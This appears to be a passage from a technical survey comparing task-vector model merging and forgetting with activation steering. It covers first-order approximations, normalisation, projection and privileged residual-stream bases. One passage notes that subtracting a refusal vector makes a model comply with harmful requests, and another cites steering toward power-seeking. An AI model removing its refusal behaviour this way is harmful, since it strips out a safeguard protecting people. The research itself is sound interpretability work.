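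$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \|J(x_m) - V\|^2 \leq \frac{L^2Q^2}{2}$$

where $L$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs in the sample and $Q$ is the fastest rate at which the derivatives change with the input. Both are worst-case bounds. Kunda and colleagues do not compute them for real models, but they do build a merging method that penalises cheap estimates of the second derivatives.

Shrinking the coefficients reduces only the first error relative to the intended effect. Halving $s$ halves the effect but cuts the bound on the first-order approximation's remainder to a quarter. The error from averaging over prompts also halves, so it stays the same size relative to the effect. Suppose fine-tuning raises a single weight by 0.5, and the two inputs are 1 and 3. The output shifts by 0.5 and 1.5, so the average shift is 1, which is twice the first shift and two-thirds of the second. At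 half the coefficient, the shifts are 0.25 and 0.75 and the average is 0.5, which is wrong by the same proportions.

Xu and colleagues tested how the size of a change affects behaviour in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B by varying a multiplier on LoRA updates, on changes to a single weight matrix, and on steering vectors. Each question had one answer that showed a target concept and a matching answer that did not, and they measured the log-odds of the first over the second. With all three methods, the log-odds rose roughly in a straight line for small multipliers, then curved and finally levelled off. The log-odds of giving a valid answer at all were highest near a multiplier of zero and fell on both sides. Changes to weights and to activations therefore both have a usable range in which the effect on behaviour is roughly proportional to the multiplier. This is only weak evidence of a common mechanism,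 because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range.

### What steering before an MLP misses

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out the first-order comparison for the gated MLP, a block that appears in every layer of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix $W_g$ produces a gate that scales each entry of $W_u h$, and $W_d$ turns the result back into a vector for the residual stream. Write $g = W_g h$, $u = W_u h$ and $m = \phi(g) \odot u$.

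If someone adds a small vector $\Delta h$ to the input, the output changes by approximately

$$W_d\big[\phi'(g)\odot u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(g)\odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

If fine-tuning changes the three matrices slightly instead, the output changes by approximately

$$\Delta W_d\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(g)\odot u \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(g)\odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big]$$

The expressions in square brackets have the same form. Changing the last matrix adds the extra term $\Delta W_d\,m$, which has no counterpart in steering before the MLP. Adila and colleagues therefore recommend adding the vector after the MLP.

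The bracketed terms have the same form but need not be equal. To match each term, a single $\Delta h$ would have to satisfy both $W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is 28,672 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Some other $\Delta h$ might still give the right total output for one input, but it would have to change from input to input.

Adila and colleagues steer after the whole block, where the MLP's output has already joined the residual stream. In a small Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's total output, so a method limited to the MLP can miss changes made elsewhere, such as in attention. They usually add a small trained function of the activation rather than a fixed vector, which makes their method closer to LoRA than to ordinary steering.

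With that input-dependent function in every layer, average accuracy on six reasoning tests came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, in models of one to eight billion parameters. With one fixed vector per layer, it was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. The loss was much larger on one of the tests, ListOps, which asks for the result of long nested operations on lists of digits. Qwen3 4B scored 77.1 on ListOps after full fine-tuning, 74.0 with the input-dependent function and 65.3 with fixed vectors. Adila and colleagues warn that their analysis is local and may fail for large changes.

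### Do merged weights give merged activations?

The first-order argument predicts that adding task vectors should roughly add their effects on activations. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a property of this kind in real models. If $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two models fine-tuned from the same base, then cross-task linearity means that

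$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_2)$$

at every layer and for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Mixing the weights gives about the same activations as mixing the activations.

They first tested this on small networks fine-tuned on rotated digits and on separate sets of photograph classes. For $\alpha$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the two sides had a cosine similarity close to 1 in the last three layers, and much closer to 1 than that of the two fine-tuned models with each other. Their lengths also nearly matched. Vision transformers and T5 models showed the same pattern when Zhou and colleagues added task vectors:

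$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_1 + \tau_2)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_1) + \tfrac{1}{2} f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_2)$$

One experiment comes close to steering. Zhou and colleagues ran each image through two versions of ViT-B/32, each with a different task vector, and averaged their activations after the ninth block. They then passed the average through the remaining layers of the unmodified base model. Those layers could do both tasks with the averaged activations, but only one with the activations of either version alone. The base model's later layers can therefore use a sum of activation changes produced by changing weights. But these changes were computed separately for each image, whereas a fixed steering vector is the same for every input.

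More pre-training made the networks more linear in this sense, while the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. Zhou and colleagues also proved that, for a single output, the error is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2$$

plus smaller terms, where $\lambda_{\max}$ limits the size of the second derivatives. This is the same kind of condition as in the bound by Kunda and colleagues: small curvature and a short distance in weight space.

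Cross-task linearity doesn't prevent interference. Zhou and colleagues call weight disentanglement roughly a consequence of it, but their theorem only shows that the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each task vector. A task vector can still change the output on other tasks' inputs.

The measurements may also overstate how accurate the predictions are. Suppose two activation vectors share a component of length 10, inherited from the base model, and each also has a change of length 1. If the changes are perpendicular to each other, the prediction of the change is completely wrong, yet the cosine similarity of the whole vectors is 0.99. Using the similarity between the fine-tuned models as a baseline reduces this problem, but subtracting the base model's activations first would be better.

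Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that subtraction in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B for mathematics, coding and translation, and compared the merged model's change in output with the weighted sum of the fine-tuned models' changes. The whole models were clearly not linear, but single layers, attention blocks and MLPs came much closer when each was given the same input before and after the weight change.

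They then used linearity to choose scaling coefficients. If effects add, a formula gives the coefficients that bring the merged outputs closest to those of the specialised models. Applied to the whole model, the formula sometimes did much worse than simply averaging the weights. For mathematics and translation, its average score was 13.4 in the 7B model and 18.9 in the 13B model, compared with 53.7 and 64.6 for averaging. Applied to attention blocks and MLPs separately, it scored 55.9 and 66.1. The separate version has many more coefficients to adjust, but this can't explain why the whole-model version did so much worse than averaging. The more likely reason is that the formula assumes effects add, which wasn't true of the whole models.

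Near-linearity was not enough for a good merge either. Individual attention heads were also close to linear, but the 7B model's three-task score was 8.2 when coefficients were chosen head by head, compared with 42.9 when they were chosen block by block.

### How far can a fixed vector go?

These results concern changes that still depend on the input. The best evidence that fixed vectors can replace a weight change comes from Meral and colleagues, who studied image generators before and after reinforcement learning. The generators start from noise and refine it over many steps. For each tuned model, Meral and colleagues froze the base model and fitted constant vectors to add to its layers, so that the steered model's predictions matched the tuned model's at each step. The fitting did not use the reward. The vectors could differ between early and late steps, and between text and image tokens,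 but they were the same for every prompt.

The table gives the share of the reward gain that the vectors recovered in four of the six image models. The mean difference is the average change in activations that reinforcement learning caused.

| Model and reward | Mean difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, predicted human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, rendering requested text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
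| Stable Diffusion 3.5, placing requested objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1, predicted human preference | 79.0% | 96.3% |

Surprisingly, adding constant vectors to the activations can improve the spelling of whatever phrase the user asks for. The vectors contain no information about the prompt, so the frozen layers must turn the same shift into a different change for each image. A LoRA update with the same number of parameters had no detectable advantage on these models.

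The poor results for the mean difference matter for any method that averages. In the text-rendering case, Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that pointed along the mean difference, and the rest kept 96% of the gain. A fixed vector can therefore reproduce a weight change's effect on behaviour without resembling its average effect on activations. Conversely, a steering vector that copies the average effect may reproduce little of the behaviour.

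Fixed vectors did worse when fine-tuning had taught the model something new. For LoRA updates that taught the base model to draw six invented people, fixed vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, less than an equally small LoRA update did. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards what it can already do. This would explain the difference, but they tested only eight tuned models, all trained with one family of algorithms.

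Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics in nearly all cases, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) tried the conversion directly by extracting a single direction from a trained LoRA update and adding it to every input. In early layers this matched the LoRA model's performance, but the results varied more and generalised less well. All of these experiments tested one behaviour at a time, and the differences between weight changes and constant vectors matter more when several behaviours are present.

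### Weight changes multiply across layers

A first-order sum omits the cross-term from the earlier two-layer example. If both weights increase by 0.5, the sum gives 2, but the true output is $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$.

Constants in a linear network produce no cross-term. If someone adds $c_1$ after the first layer and $c_2$ after the second, the output is

$$W_2(W_1x + c_1) + c_2 = W_2W_1x + W_2c_1 + c_2$$

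and no term contains both constants. With the numbers above and constants of 0.5, the output is exactly 2.

The gap between the first-order sum and the true output widens with depth. If an input of 1 passes through 32 layers that each multiply by 1, and fine-tuning raises every weight by 0.05, the first-order sum gives 2.6 but the true output is about 4.8. This is an extreme case, because real changes rarely reinforce each other so consistently across layers. Still, it suggests why Dai and colleagues found that single layers are nearly linear and whole models are not.

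These products also occur within a single task vector, where they are part of what the model learned in fine-tuning. A first-order steering vector leaves them out, so it can be a poor copy of even a single behaviour. They seem less important as a cause of interference, since Zhu found that removing the cross-term between two task vectors repaired nothing.

### A steering vector is always on

A weight change can do nothing at all on inputs that don't concern it. Suppose that inputs from task A reach a layer as the activation (1, 0) and inputs from task B as (0, 1), and that fine-tuning on task A makes the change

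$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Task A's inputs then shift by (0.4, 0.4), and task B's don't shift. Averaging over equal numbers of inputs from both tasks gives a constant shift of (0.2, 0.2). Applying it to every input gives task A only half the shift it needs and interferes with task B, which the original change left alone. Doubling the coefficient gives task A its full shift but also doubles the unwanted shift in task B.

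The later layers can undo some of this, because they may respond to the same constant differently on different inputs. Meral and colleagues trace one way this happens, through attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens read from one another. If a constant shifts all the text tokens' keys, which decide how much attention they attract, then an image token's attention to text changes from $m$ to $m'$ according to

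$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{q\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q$ is the image token's query, $\delta$ is the shift in the keys and $d$ is their dimension. Suppose the exponential equals 2. A token that paid 25% of its attention to text now pays 40%, while one that paid 90% now pays 95%. In the text-rendering model, when Meral and colleagues made the image tokens read the unsteered text keys and values, only 20.5% of the steering vectors' gain remained. For the model tuned by reinforcement learning, the same replacement left 26.4%, so the constants and the weight changes seem to work through much the same route.

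It also matters whether a behaviour should depend on the input. Weight disentanglement assumes that each task has its own inputs, but a person who steers towards formal language and bullet points usually wants both in every answer. A constant vector suits that goal because it acts on every input. But the two vectors must then work on the same activations, so separating their inputs cannot prevent interference.

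### Normalisation makes steering vectors interact

In a purely linear network, the effects of constant vectors would add. But transformers normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard length before it enters each attention block and each MLP. This makes the effect of one steering vector depend on all the others.

Suppose the activation $h$ and the steering vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are mutually perpendicular and each have length 10. Adding $v_1$ to $h$ gives a vector of length $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$, and the component along $v_1$ is $10/14.1 = 0.71$ of that length. Adding $v_2$ as well raises the total length to 17.3 and reduces this fraction to 0.58. The next block therefore reads $v_1$ about 18% more weakly, even though $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular.

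| Perpendicular vectors added | Share of $v_1$, vectors of length 10 | Share of $v_1$, vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.0995 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.0990 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.0976 |

The effect depends on how long the steering vectors are relative to the activation. When they are a tenth as long, a second vector weakens the first by only half a per cent. A first-order calculation does not capture the effect. For vectors of length 10, it gives $v_1$ a share of 1.0 with or without $v_2$.

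The same normalisation applies in merged models, since weight changes also alter the residual stream. The problem is probably worse for steering when the vectors are long compared with the activations.

Larger coefficients can't fully solve it. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length can each have a share of at most $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and they reach it only if nothing of $h$ is left. In the example, scaling both vectors up enough to restore the strength each had alone would leave the prompt with almost no influence. Even without scaling, adding the second vector also reduces the share of $h$ from 0.71 to 0.58. That might be one reason text became less coherent when Subbiah and colleagues kept two steering vectors at full strength.

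## Does subtracting a behaviour work the same way in both spaces?

Subtracting a task vector or a steering vector largely reverses the effect that adding it has on the target behaviour. The side effects don't reverse, because a large enough change in either direction tends to damage the rest of the model. Both would reverse exactly if the model's response to the vector were strictly first-order.

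### Forgetting by subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues introduced both adding and subtracting task vectors. To make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic, they fine-tuned it on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. They ran a toxicity classifier on 1,000 generated texts and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower means better prediction).

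| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments badly, destroyed the model. Subtraction clearly beat the random vector. Its advantage over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is less certain, because subtraction produced about 8 toxic texts and fine-tuning about 18.

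They also subtracted task vectors for the eight image tasks from CLIP ViT-L/14, one at a time. Average accuracy on the task to forget fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs that served as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy to the same 72.9%, but lowered accuracy on the task to forget only to 60.9%.

Adding these task vectors at full strength also lowered control accuracy, to 72.6%. In the smaller ViT-B/32, adding them lowered control accuracy from 63.4% to 48.2%, and subtracting them lowered it to 60.9%. If the effect on control accuracy were first-order, one of the two operations should have raised it.

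Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the image test with first-order models. They chose the coefficient that forgot the most while keeping 95% of control accuracy. The table gives the accuracy that remained on the target task, so lower is better:

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary model and task vectors | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| First-order model, ordinary task vectors | 14.8% | 12.1% |
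| First-order model, fine-tuned as such | 10.9% | 7.9% |

Using ordinary task vectors in a first-order model made addition much worse but forgetting better. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger weight disentanglement. Forgetting is also easier, because the model only has to become wrong on the target task, whereas addition has to preserve what made the specialised models accurate. Liu and colleagues report that the OrthoReg penalty, which also aims at disentanglement, lowered target accuracy by a further 10.2 points in one setting on ViT-L/14 without hurting ImageNet accuracy.

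Testing only on ImageNet may understate how much subtraction damages other tasks. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, subtracted task vectors from several large image-text models and used two control tasks, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals). Target accuracy fell from 58.3% to 28.2%. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by 13.4 points.

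Their own method multiplies the model's final image representation by a matrix, which they fold into the last layer's weights. At half strength, it lowered target accuracy by 23.0 points, CIFAR-100 accuracy by 1.0 and ImageNet accuracy by 1.7. At full strength, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Beyond that, target and control accuracy fell at about the same rate, so the extra forgetting was no longer selective.

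### Steering in both directions

Subtracting a steering vector can also reverse its effect. For example, subtracting the refusal vector makes a model comply with harmful requests. Xu and colleagues give the most direct comparison with weight changes, because they scaled weight changes, LoRA updates and steering vectors by multipliers ranging from negative to positive. They made the changes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, targeting psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench.

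Both of their scores come from the probabilities of the matched answers to a question $q$, $A_+$ with the concept and $A_-$ without it:

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_+|q)}{P(A_-|q)}, \qquad \text{usefulness} = \log\frac{P(A_+|q)+P(A_-|q)}{1-P(A_+|q)-P(A_-|q)}$$

The usefulness score (they call it utility) is a rough proxy, because any good answer outside the pair counts against the model.

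Preference followed the three-stage curve described earlier (nearly straight, then bending, then level). Usefulness peaked near zero, fell on both sides, and then also levelled off, though sometimes a small dose in either direction raised it slightly. These curves resemble the image results in that the target behaviour reverses while the damage occurs in both directions.

Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary activations stay near a certain region, and that later layers handle activations outside it badly. They model this with a decay factor $D(m)$ that shrinks as the coefficient $m$ carries the activation away from the region:

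$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{usefulness} = \beta' D(m) + b'$$

The curves fit well, usually with an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. But they use separate decay settings for positive and negative coefficients, which gives the preference curve nine adjustable numbers. With that many, a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

Predicting preference on new questions was harder. On AxBench, curves fitted to the training questions had an $R^2$ of 0.75 and 0.80 on the test questions for difference-in-means vectors in the two models. For ordinary fine-tuning of one weight matrix, the $R^2$ was −4.25 and −12.03, much worse than always guessing the average. The difference may arise because the effect of a weight change depends on the input, though the difference-in-means curve also failed on one of the other datasets.

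### Comparing equal positive and negative doses

A simple calculation separates the part of an effect that reverses from the part that doesn't. Let $h(s)$ be an activation, or any smooth score, when the coefficient is $s$. Expanding around zero gives

$$h(s) = h(0) + s\,h'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2h''(0) + \dots$$

In $h(-s)$, the first-order term has the opposite sign. Adding the two doses and subtracting twice the baseline therefore leaves

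$$h(s) + h(-s) - 2h(0) = s^2h''(0) + \text{higher even powers of } s$$

This vector is zero if the response is purely linear. To compare methods, researchers could divide its length by the length of $h(s) - h(-s)$, which contains the part of the response that reverses when the sign of $s$ does.

In the earlier network, both weights equal 1. Adding 0.5 to each gives an output of 2.25, and subtracting 0.5 from each gives 0.25. The even part is $2.25 + 0.25 - 2 = 0.5$ and the difference between the two outputs is 2, so the ratio of the even part to the difference is 0.25. Halving the dose halves the ratio to 0.125.

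For a steering vector, the even part is exactly zero at the layer where the vector is added, so it has to be measured at a later layer or at the output. Normalisation produces an even part immediately. If the activation and the steering vector are perpendicular and equally long, the normalised activation has a component along the steering vector of 0.71 when the vector is added and −0.71 when it is subtracted. These cancel when the two effects are summed. The component along the original activation falls from 1 to 0.71 in both cases, and this drop does not cancel. It could be one reason why usefulness falls with both positive and negative steering.

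Cubic terms cancel in this test along with linear ones, so a symmetric S-shaped curve would pass even though it levels off. Researchers should therefore also check whether doubling $s$ doubles $h(s) - h(-s)$. Percentages are a poor choice of score because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. GPT-2's toxicity rate, for example, started at 4.8%, so it could not have fallen by more than 4.8 points, but it rose by 52 with fine-tuning. A coefficient of 1 also means different things for a task vector and a steering vector, so a fair comparison would use coefficients that shift the target behaviour equally.

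### Subtracting a vector or projecting it out

People also remove behaviours by projecting a direction out of the activations, which is a different operation. If $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the two operations are

$$\text{subtract: } h' = h - \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{project out: } h' = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

Suppose the activations for three prompts have components of 3, 1 and 0 along $\hat v$. Subtracting 2 units gives 1, −1 and −2, which leaves some of the behaviour in the first and may push the other two towards its opposite. Projecting out $\hat v$ sets all three components to 0. This needs no coefficient and leaves the third unchanged, but it can't produce the opposite behaviour. Zero may also not be a neutral value. If harmful requests average 6 along a direction and harmless ones average 4, projection moves both far from their normal values.

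Projection is also closer to a weight change. When the projected activation enters a linear layer, the output is

$$W h' = (W - W\hat v\hat v^\top)\,h$$

Projecting out a direction is a rank-one change to the weights, whereas subtracting a constant only changes a bias. Combining projections causes its own kind of interference. For example, projecting (1, 0) out of the activation (1, 1) gives (0, 1), and then projecting out (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along the first direction, now negative. Removing both directions requires projecting out the whole subspace they span.

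Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, apply a softer version of projection to task vectors. They want a model to forget part of its training data, for which no separate task vector exists. In each layer, they find the main directions of the activations that this data produces, and remove part of the whole task vector's response to those directions. For a single direction $q$, their objective is lowest when the method subtracts

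$$\tau_F = \frac{\tau\, q\, q^\top}{1+\gamma+\lambda c}$$

Here $c$ is the share of $q$'s squared length that lies within the main directions of the data to keep, $\lambda$ penalises damage to that data, and $\gamma$ limits the size of the edit. With both penalties at zero, the edit is a full projection. With $\lambda = 2$, $\gamma = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, it removes half as much. Tang and colleagues found that the $\lambda$ penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement over full projection, so removing a shared direction completely seems to do avoidable harm.

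### Subtracting one vector while adding another

Fixes for sign conflicts behave differently when we add one behaviour and subtract another than when we add both. Subtracting a vector flips the sign of all its entries, so coordinates where the two vectors agreed now conflict, and vice versa. If the vectors conflicted at a fraction $f$ of the coordinates where both are non-zero, they now conflict at $1-f$ of them.

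Subtracting a vector instead of adding it hardly changes the conflict rate when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. For the two app specialists, the rate would go from 48.1% to 51.9%. But the Laya specialists' vectors had the same sign at 88% of the coordinates where both had large entries, and subtracting one from another would turn all of those matches into conflicts.

Sign election then does something quite different from plain subtraction. Take $a = (0.9, 0.5)$ and $b = (0.8, 0.6)$, and skip trimming:

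| | Plain arithmetic | Sign election and disjoint mean |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | (1.7, 1.1) | (0.85, 0.55) |
| $a - b$ | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.9, −0.6) |

Adding the two vectors gives the same direction with or without sign election. Plain subtraction cancels most of what they share, but sign election brings it back almost arbitrarily, adding the shared change at one coordinate and subtracting it at the other. TIES therefore prevents the cancellation one wants when isolating what distinguishes two behaviours.

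No rule about signs can help if two tasks need the same change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, tested this with pairs of tasks that classify coloured digits as odd or even. They added task 1's vector at full strength and varied the coefficient of task 2's, looking for the best model at both tasks and the best model that kept task 1 but forgot task 2. Each cell gives the accuracy on task 1, then on task 2:

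| Relation between colour and parity in the two tasks | Learn both | Forget task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 91.8%, 88.4% | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Similar | 95.6%, 92.5% | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Opposite | 79.5%, 62.5% | 94.2%, 5.0% |

Similar tasks are easy to combine and hard to separate, and the reverse is true of opposite tasks. This pattern is weaker in language models. When Li and colleagues subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book from Phi-1.5, a measure of overlap with the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for its sequel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

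Reversing all the vectors together, by contrast, leaves every conflict in place and simply reverses the TIES result. Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, merged up to 30 task vectors, trained on the same image task with different settings, and subtracted the result from ViT-B/32. Averaged over eight tasks, accuracy on the target task fell to 26.2% with TIES and 22.5% with plain averaging, while control accuracy was about half a point higher with TIES. NegMerge, which keeps only the coordinates where all the vectors agree in sign, lowered target accuracy to 20.8%.

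In car model recognition, subtracting only the entries whose signs all agreed left 27.4% accuracy, while subtracting only the conflicting entries left 40.2%. This suggests that shared signs identify useful entries when the vectors come from one task. However, entries with shared signs probably also have larger averages, so a fair control would match their magnitude.

*CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies trimming, sign election and the disjoint mean to a series of reversed task vectors, one for each forgetting request. The goal is to stop forgotten classes from returning after later requests. The method kept accuracy on the forgotten ImageNet classes near zero, but the main comparison is with other forgetting methods rather than a plain sum of the same vectors, so that comparison doesn't show that sign election was responsible.

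The sign of a steering vector is partly a matter of naming. Swapping the two sets of examples in a difference in means reverses the vector, so a "formality" vector becomes an "informality" vector, and its conflicts with a "brevity" vector become agreements. A conflict rate between steering vectors therefore means little until the researcher multiplies each vector by its intended coefficient, including the sign. A task vector doesn't have this ambiguity because it always points from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

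## Do trimming and sign election make sense for steering vectors?

Trimming and sign election work on one coordinate at a time, so they make sense for steering vectors only if individual coordinates of the residual stream are meaningful. The transformer architecture gives these coordinates almost no meaning, and training adds a little. Researchers can detect this effect of training, but it is probably too weak to make sign election useful. The case for trimming is stronger because steering vectors often work nearly as well with most of their entries removed, although much of that robustness would appear in any coordinate system.

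### The result depends on the axes

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the steering vectors are (3, 1) and (−2, 2). The signs conflict at the first coordinate, and sign election keeps the 3 because it has the larger magnitude. The signs agree at the second coordinate, so the disjoint mean is the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. Without trimming, the result is (3, 1.5).

If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, which is the same as describing them with different axes, their entries become (1.41, 2.83) and (−2.83, 0). Sign election then keeps −2.83 in the first coordinate and 2.83 in the second. Rotating this result back gives (0, 4).

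| Operation | Original axes | Rotated by 45° and back |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Sign election and disjoint mean | (3, 1.5) | (0, 4) |
| Trimming (3, 1) to its largest entry | (3, 0) | (2, 2) |

The two results of sign election point 63° apart, even though the steering vectors and the angle between them are the same in both columns. Sums, averages and projections don't have this problem because their results don't depend on the choice of axes.

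The original axes would be the right ones if each had its own meaning. For example, if the first coordinate controlled formality and the second controlled length, we could reasonably resolve conflicts in each one separately. Researchers call such a coordinate system a privileged basis.

### When can someone rotate the residual stream?

A rotation of the residual stream leaves a transformer's behaviour unchanged if the surrounding weights can absorb it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains this for a block that reads the stream $x$ through one matrix and writes to it through another:

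$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the non-linear step in between. Let $Q$ be a rotation, and replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new block $F'$ receives the rotated stream $Qx$ and computes

$$F'(Qx) = QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,F(x)$$

The new output is the old output, rotated. If we change every block this way, along with the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions, the rotated model gives the same answers as the original to every prompt.

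The rotation must also be compatible with normalisation. *SliceGPT* (2024), which uses such rotations to shrink models, shows that this holds for RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides an activation by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. Most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. These gains depend on the axes, but one can fold them into the next matrix before rotating. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. *SliceGPT* folds that step into the neighbouring matrices too. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists cases where the weights can't absorb a rotation, such as when the output matrix is frozen or the gains aren't folded in.

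Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a trained model with 200 million parameters and a single gain for all coordinates. They rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The loss, about 3.02, changed by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

Steering the rotated copy with $Qv$ has exactly the same effect as steering the original model with $v$. But rotating the vectors and then electing signs doesn't give the same result as electing signs and then rotating. Two models that behave identically could therefore behave differently after TIES combines the same two steering vectors in each, and we couldn't tell from the models' behaviour which result was right.

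### Weight matrices have part of the same problem

The same objection applies to the residual-stream side of an MLP's weight matrix. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and each column belongs to one coordinate of the residual stream. The non-linear step acts on each hidden unit separately, so mixing two units would change what the network computes. This is why *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which disguises a model's activations by transforming them, only reorders the hidden units, although it rotates the residual stream freely.

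Rotating the residual stream mixes the entries within each row. If two task vectors change one unit's incoming weights by (3, 1) and (−2, 2), sign election again gives (3, 1.5) or (0, 4), depending on the choice of axes. In attention, the axes on both sides of some matrices can be rotated without changing the model's output. *Privacy from Symmetry* rotates the queries and keys together, because attention depends only on their dot products.

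Training also ties weights to their coordinates, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) tested how much this matters by rotating the space of weights in which Adam works. Training went about as well as before with rotations on the output side of each layer, worse with rotations on the input side, and worse still with rotations across whole layers or the whole model.

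The changes that Adam makes in fine-tuning therefore depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A difference-in-means steering vector is computed by subtracting average activations, so Adam can affect its coordinates only through the model's earlier training. So using the model's own coordinates for TIES is easier to justify with task vectors than with steering vectors, but this doesn't show that they are the best ones. In the KnOTS experiments described earlier, TIES gained three or four points after a change of coordinates.

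### Training gives the stream's coordinates some meaning

Some axes do stand out in trained models. A few coordinates of the residual stream can reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation should look normally distributed. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

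Elhage and colleagues then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and each layer's computation. These models learned just as well as ordinary ones, so the special coordinates seem to be a side effect of training that the model doesn't need. They suspected that the Adam optimizer was the cause, and later experiments support this. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent had no privileged basis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but made it compute its gradient averages in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the extreme activations.

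Extreme values don't make a coordinate meaningful, though. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of meaning in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using twelve language models of up to three billion parameters. For each coordinate in one model, they found the single coordinate in another that correlated with it best across a set of sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. If the axes were arbitrary, randomly rotated coordinates would match as well as the original ones.

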